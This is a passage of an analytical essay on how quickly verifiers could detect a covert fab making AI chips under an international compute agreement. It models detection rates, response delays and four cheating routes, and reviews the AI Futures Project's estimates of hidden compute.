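The enrichment record suggests a detection rate of 0.16 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.38. At an illustrative rate of 0.3 a year, nearly twice the central estimate but still inside the interval, a fab that needs five years has a 78% chance of being found before it delivers, and one that needs two years has a 45% chance.

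If governments need A years to act, only discoveries in the first T − A years count:

chance of useful warning = 1 − exp(−r × (T − A))

Allowing one year for the response lowers the chance of useful warning from 78% to 70% for the long project, and from 45% to 26% for the short one. The drop is larger for the short project because the response takes up half the time it must stay hidden. If the response takes longer than the project, the chance of useful warning is zero, however good the verifier's satellites are.

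The rate is unlikely to stay the same throughout, since a construction site, a hall full of new tools and a working production line leave different evidence. A fab has to escape notice in every stage, so the chances of escape multiply and the exponents add:

chance of detection before output = 1 − exp(−(r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + r₃T₃))

The next table compares two invented verifiers trying to detect the same five-year project. One relies mostly on early evidence, such as satellite images and a register of fabs, and the other on late evidence, such as finished chips and data centres.

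| | Early-evidence verifier | Late-evidence verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rate while the building goes up (2 years) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rate during tool installation (1 year) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rate during qualification and production (2 years) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Found before output | 78% | 78% |
| Found at least one year before | 73% | 67% |
| Found at least two years before | 67% | 50% |

The two verifiers look equally good apart from when they make their discoveries. The longer a government takes to respond, the earlier evidence must arrive to be useful, so a government that expects to need two years to act should spend its money on early evidence.

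An average detection rate can also overstate the chance of finding a fab. Suppose half of all covert fabs face a rate of 0.6 per year and the other half are so well hidden that nobody will ever find them. The average rate is still 0.3, but the chance of finding a five-year project is only 48%, compared with 78% if every fab faced a rate of 0.3. The higher rate for the first half doesn't make up for the fabs that nobody will find. The enrichment record may contain such a mixture, but nine plants are too few to tell.

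### From enrichment plants to fabs

The detection rate comes from enrichment plants, so applying it to fabs needs some justification. Fabs should be easier to find, because a fab needs far more people than a centrifuge plant and depends on far more companies. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by AI Futures Project and The Substrate, reports that ASML has 5,100 suppliers and that each extreme-ultraviolet machine has more than 100,000 components. A covert fab with older lithography machines would avoid some of that dependence, but it would still need a working tool for every step. Large buildings are also hard to hide. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* recounts a 2025 Financial Times report that used satellite images to show how quickly Huawei had built several large facilities in Shenzhen.

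However, fabs are harder to identify than enrichment plants. Enrichment leaves uranium particles that an inspector can pick up with a swab, as inspectors did in Iran. A fab that makes forbidden chips uses the same silicon, gases and machines as one that makes legal chips, so no sample from its drains would prove a violation.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, summarises work by political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why this matters. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive. Biotechnology is part of ordinary industry, and the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places large AI data centres uneasily between the two. A fab is probably closer to the fermenter, because its innocent uses are so common.

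Ordinary fabs make a forbidden one hard to identify, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one forbidden fab exists among the roughly 635 that companies built on new sites over three decades, and analysts have a screening method that flags a forbidden fab 90% of the time and an ordinary one 5% of the time. They would flag about 32 ordinary fabs, so any flagged fab would have only about a 3% chance of being the forbidden one. Analysts looking for centrifuge halls have far fewer innocent buildings to rule out.

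The dependence on suppliers may also be weaker protection than it sounds. Semafor reports that the team that built China's lithography prototype used parts from older ASML machines. A verifier who watched only new orders could miss such parts.

A fab is therefore easier to notice than an enrichment plant but harder to identify. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. Detection rates between 0.16 and 0.3 seem reasonable for a new fab on a new site. The lower rate applies if the fab is no easier to identify than an enrichment plant, and the higher one if its size makes it somewhat easier. If fabs had to be registered, a rate of 0.3 or more would be justified.

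### Confirming, sharing and acting

Allowing one year for the response is optimistic. Iran did not suspend enrichment until more than a year after Natanz was exposed. The IAEA took 14 months to go from suspecting the new building at Yongbyon to identifying it as an enrichment plant, and nobody could stop it. Western governments appear to have known about Fordow for two or three years before they announced it. For a five-year fab and a detection rate of 0.3, the chance of useful warning falls from 70% if the response takes one year to 59% if it takes two and 45% if it takes three.

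Force can be quicker. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, and in 2025 it bombed Iran's known enrichment plants. But a government would presumably want better evidence before bombing a building that might make car chips than before bombing a centrifuge hall.

Some of the delay comes from governments that know about a violation and keep quiet. Carnegie and Carson, in *Replication Data for: The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to expose violations by others but hold back because doing so could reveal how they found out. A photograph can show how sharp a satellite's camera is, and a detail that few people knew can identify an informant. The state with the best evidence therefore has good reason to withhold it, especially if it hopes to learn more from the same source.

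An international body that can keep secrets can reduce the problem, because it can check intelligence and act on it without showing it to every member. Carnegie and Carson tested this with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They conclude that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also warn that governments with good intelligence gain quiet influence over the agency, and that the public learns less about why it acts.

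An AI verifier would need the same ability from its first day. Without it, the effective detection date might be when a government decides it can risk disclosing the site, which could be years after its own analysts were sure.

The inspected state also has secrets to protect. Daley starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is so rare because the access needed to judge whether a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. The conflict is worst when outsiders can't see enough on their own and inspectors have to enter places, such as a declared fab, where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. To check that the fab makes no extra AI chips, inspectors would want to know how many wafers it processes, what its yield is and which customers it serves, all of which a rival government would also want to know for purposes other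 than verification.

Better technology may not ease this conflict. Daley expects AI to help analysts infer more from the same records, including things the inspected state never meant to disclose, so the state will restrict the records. That leaves more doubt about compliance, and the other side asks for more access. As a partial remedy, he proposes designing monitoring so that each side can verify what the other has collected, and testing before the agreement how much a monitoring method reveals, though he accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

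Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, not seismologists' calculations. The two sides never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. A suspected fab would start a similar argument, because a government that did not want a confrontation could always find an innocent explanation for the building.

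Detecting a secret fab late can still be useful because the fab makes chips month after month. By contrast, Daley writes that a system that discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the trained model "provides information, not a warning". On the middle schedule, the fab makes its 100,000th H100-equivalent in month 61 and its millionth in month 80. Governments that shut it down in month 65 would be late by the 100,000-chip standard but would still prevent most of the harm by the million-chip standard.

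### Four ways to obtain forbidden chips

The estimates below allow one year for the response unless otherwise noted. They show what follows from different assumptions and are not statistical intervals.

A new fab on a new site takes about five years on the middle schedule. The chance of useful warning is then 47% at a detection rate of 0.16 and 70% at 0.3. The slow schedule takes more than eight years, which raises those chances to 69% and 89%. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which is poorly known. For the five-year fab, the chance would be 18% at the low end of the interval from the enrichment record and 78% at the high end.

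If the owner converts an existing building and already has the tools, the fast schedule takes two and a half years, which leaves eighteen months for a useful discovery. At a discovery rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of one in that time is 36%. At 0.1 a year, it falls to 14%. The lower rate may be more realistic because there is no new building shell for satellites to photograph.

The result depends mainly on whether anyone notices the owner collecting tools beforehand. If the collecting took three years and the verifier had a 0.2 yearly rate of discovering it, the chance of detection would rise from 36% to 65%. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, though as a precaution for later, when they expect smaller covert fabs to become feasible. The possibility of a conversion is a reason to start tracking equipment earlier. Tracking that begins with the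 agreement would miss tools bought before it, so the verifier would also need a count of the machines each state already has.

**An undeclared line inside a declared fab.** If the fab already runs a suitable process and has a chip design, the first forbidden wafers take three months. A line that processes 5,000 wafers a month then needs another two months to make 100,000 H100-equivalents at a 39% yield, or four and a half months at an 18% yield. The whole violation takes five to seven and a half months, so detection gives no useful warning if the response takes a year.

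Only inspectors who are already on site could be fast enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits among the methods for catching unauthorised production, and it rates fab inspection as highly feasible within a year. If each monthly audit had a 15% chance of exposing the line and inspectors could stop it within a month, they would catch it in time in 48% to 62% of cases.

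A patient owner could instead divert 500 wafers a month over two to four years, which would make the discrepancy in the records a tenth as large. If each audit had only a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of catching the line in time would be 20% to 37%. The most influential assumption is how accurately inspectors can account for wafers and yield.

If a state leaves the agreement and openly switches a known fab to AI chips, its rivals know about the fab on the first day, so the warning depends on how long the switch takes. A large fab that already runs a suitable process and has memory in stock could pass 100,000 H100-equivalents a little over three months after it starts, which is a few days after its first wafers come out. A fab that has to install new tools and qualify a new process might need about two years, the time from tools to 100,000 H100-equivalents on the fast schedule. If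 the response takes a year, the useful warning is about minus nine months for the first fab and plus one year for the second.

A required notice period would add to that warning if the state kept the fab on permitted work until the notice ran out. So would any rule that kept fabs further from readiness. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production as a last resort, which they consider feasible because so few factories make AI chips. A halted fab can restart, though. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its latest scenario proposes destroying the fabs and the most advanced lithography machines and dispersing the teams that built them. The commenter expects rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, which would give far more warning than inspections could.

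| Route | Time to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Useful warning | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fab on a new site | 5 to 8 years | 47–89% chance | Detection rate per year |
| Converted building, tools in hand | 2.5 years | 14–65% chance | Whether anyone notices the tools being collected |
| Undeclared line in a declared fab | 5 months to 4 years | 0–62% chance | Accuracy and speed of audits |
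| Known fab switched openly | 3 months to 2 years | −9 months to +1 year | Whether the fab already runs a suitable process |

The verifier has the best odds on the route that most resembles Natanz, so a state that could choose freely among the four would avoid it. China could plausibly use any of the other three, but a state without a chip industry could not, because it has no suitable fab to misuse and would struggle to find tools or experienced engineers for a conversion.

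### The AI Futures Project's estimates of hidden compute

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. Because either government could cheat, the group estimated how much compute a government could hide. The estimate covers existing chips, which makes it a useful comparison for a secret fab.

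The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the agreement could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Commenters on AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quote these figures, along with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The post's author replied that this median does not yet allow for detection. The same percentages of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000, so the 1.5 million median implies a much larger world stock by the time of the deal.

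On the middle schedule, the example fab would need about seven and a half years to make 1.5 million H100-equivalents, whereas the diverted chips would be available on the day the agreement began.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains why the group can tolerate some cheating. The group expects the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and the size of data centres. It calculates that if China hid the remaining 1.5% and used it to build the most dangerous military AI it could, gaining a decisive advantage would still take more than a decade. The group's model implies that having a tenth of the compute makes the final acceleration of AI research about six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8). The AI Futures Project calls this relation central to its estimates and says its members had different intuitions about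 covert projects.

One reader points out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might match the processing power of over a million human brains, which seems like plenty for a secret research project. The post's author replies that a covert project can benefit from leaked ideas but can't get chips that way. The plan therefore slows the discovery of better algorithms and lets monitored compute grow, so that the hidden share matters less over time. Another critic thinks the plan does too little to stop researchers from sharing new discoveries, and that a sufficiently efficient algorithm could make modest hardware dangerous. In that case, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be far too high a threshold, and every date in this comparison would come earlier.

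The commenter who wants to destroy the fabs is less worried about secret projects, because they put the chance that espionage would expose one above 70% and expect the other side to bomb it. The formula gives about the same chance for four years at a rate of 0.3. The commenter also doubts that either government would start one, since both would fear AI. Another participant replies that each country would still gain power by building a slightly stronger AI than the agreement allows, so shared fear might lead to a stricter limit, but countries would still be tempted to break it.

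Destroying the supply chain could also make a small hidden stock of chips more valuable. In a reply, the AI Futures Project suggests that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage in a world full of monitored compute, but might bring a real one if everyone else had given up their chips. The group doesn't think the answer is obvious.

A covert fab could also replace hidden chips as they wear out. If AI chips last about five years, as the same commenter suggests, a secret stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 20,000 replacements a year. With a 39% yield and enough memory, the example fab gets about ten H100-equivalents from each wafer, so roughly 170 wafers a month would maintain the stock. The stock of 1.5 million would need about 2,500 wafers a month. A diversion of 170 wafers a month would be very hard to spot at a large declared fab, and it would matter more each year the agreement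 lasted.

Chips have a counterpart to the open switch. The AI Futures Project reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who warns that its plan accumulates "dry tinder", huge amounts of compute that the rules keep away from dangerous research but that governments could quickly redirect if the agreement collapsed. A state with that compute would have little reason to wait for a fab. In response, the AI Futures Project suggests a version of its plan that limits compute instead of algorithms.

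### If AI speeds up both hiding and finding

The detection rate comes from decades when people did the hiding and the searching. AI may change both, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models what happens if AI helps one side faster than the other.

The model gives each side a score. Technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret start at 20, and technologies that help outsiders detect it start at 50. The hiders' score rises along an S-curve towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for their own reasons. The detectors' score rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve verification only after a crisis, as they did after the discoveries in Iraq. The difference between the scores sets the chance of catching an attempt:

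chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + exp(0.4 × (hiders' score − detectors' score)))

The 0.10 is a minimum, since even excellent concealment can fail. Allison and Herzog assume that states worldwide make a total of 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. If N is the expected number of attempts that escape detection over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N).

The model runs at three speeds of AI progress, in which the hiders' technologies initially double every 36, 25 or 7 months. Other runs include a crash programme to improve detection, with three large improvements within six years, or let the number of attempts rise as much as fourfold once states see that hiding has become easy.

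| Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years | Doubling every 36 months | Every 25 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detection | 16% | 23% | 33% |
| Crash programme | Under 1% | 12% | 32% |
| Ordinary detection, more attempts when hiding is easy | 16% | 30% | 76% |
| Crash programme, more attempts when hiding is easy | Under 1% | 12% | 59% |

At the slowest rate of technological progress, the hiders overtake the detectors after a little more than six years, but the crash programme prevents this. At the fastest rate, they overtake the detectors after about a year, and the programme barely helps unless it also discourages new attempts. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments facing such rapid progress would do better to control the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

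The article offers the model as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast, and its percentages should be treated the same way. The model's starting scores imply that detection is almost certain today, whereas the enrichment record suggests a chance of about 55% for a plant that needs five years. The rate of attempts is based partly on four discovered programmes since 1991, although two of them began earlier and any programme that nobody found is left out. The article also claims that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk when AI progress is fastest, but its formula gives a reduction of about 6%.

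Other researchers doubt that states would learn to use the new tools so quickly. Allison and Herzog cite an argument that weak institutions and a lack of hands-on knowledge slowed earlier nuclear programmes and will slow the use of AI too. They reply that commercial AI is already widely used, so governments can draw on experienced people. The sceptics have a stronger case for fabs, because AI might help engineers find defects sooner, but it can't make concrete set faster, and a wafer still spends about three months on the line.

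The model does not track the timing of individual projects, so its results do not translate directly into lead time, but the formula for useful warning can show the same race. Suppose AI helps a covert owner finish a five-year fab in three years. With a one-year response and a detection rate of 0.3 per year, the chance of useful warning drops from 70% to 45%. The verifier would have to double the detection rate to 0.6 to get back to 70%. If AI also improved concealment enough to halve the original rate to 0.15, the chance would be 26%.

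Some of the improvement in detection might come from AI itself. The AI Futures Project particularly wants to speed up the development of reliable lie detectors and of AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets. Such audits would ease the conflict between transparency and security at a declared fab. The group acknowledges that lie detectors have downsides and wants them developed openly, so that no single government or company controls them.

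On the other hand, cheaper surveillance could help less than expected. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available but also flood analysts with noise and disinformation. It concludes that human sources will matter more, but warns that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which may make those sources harder to meet.
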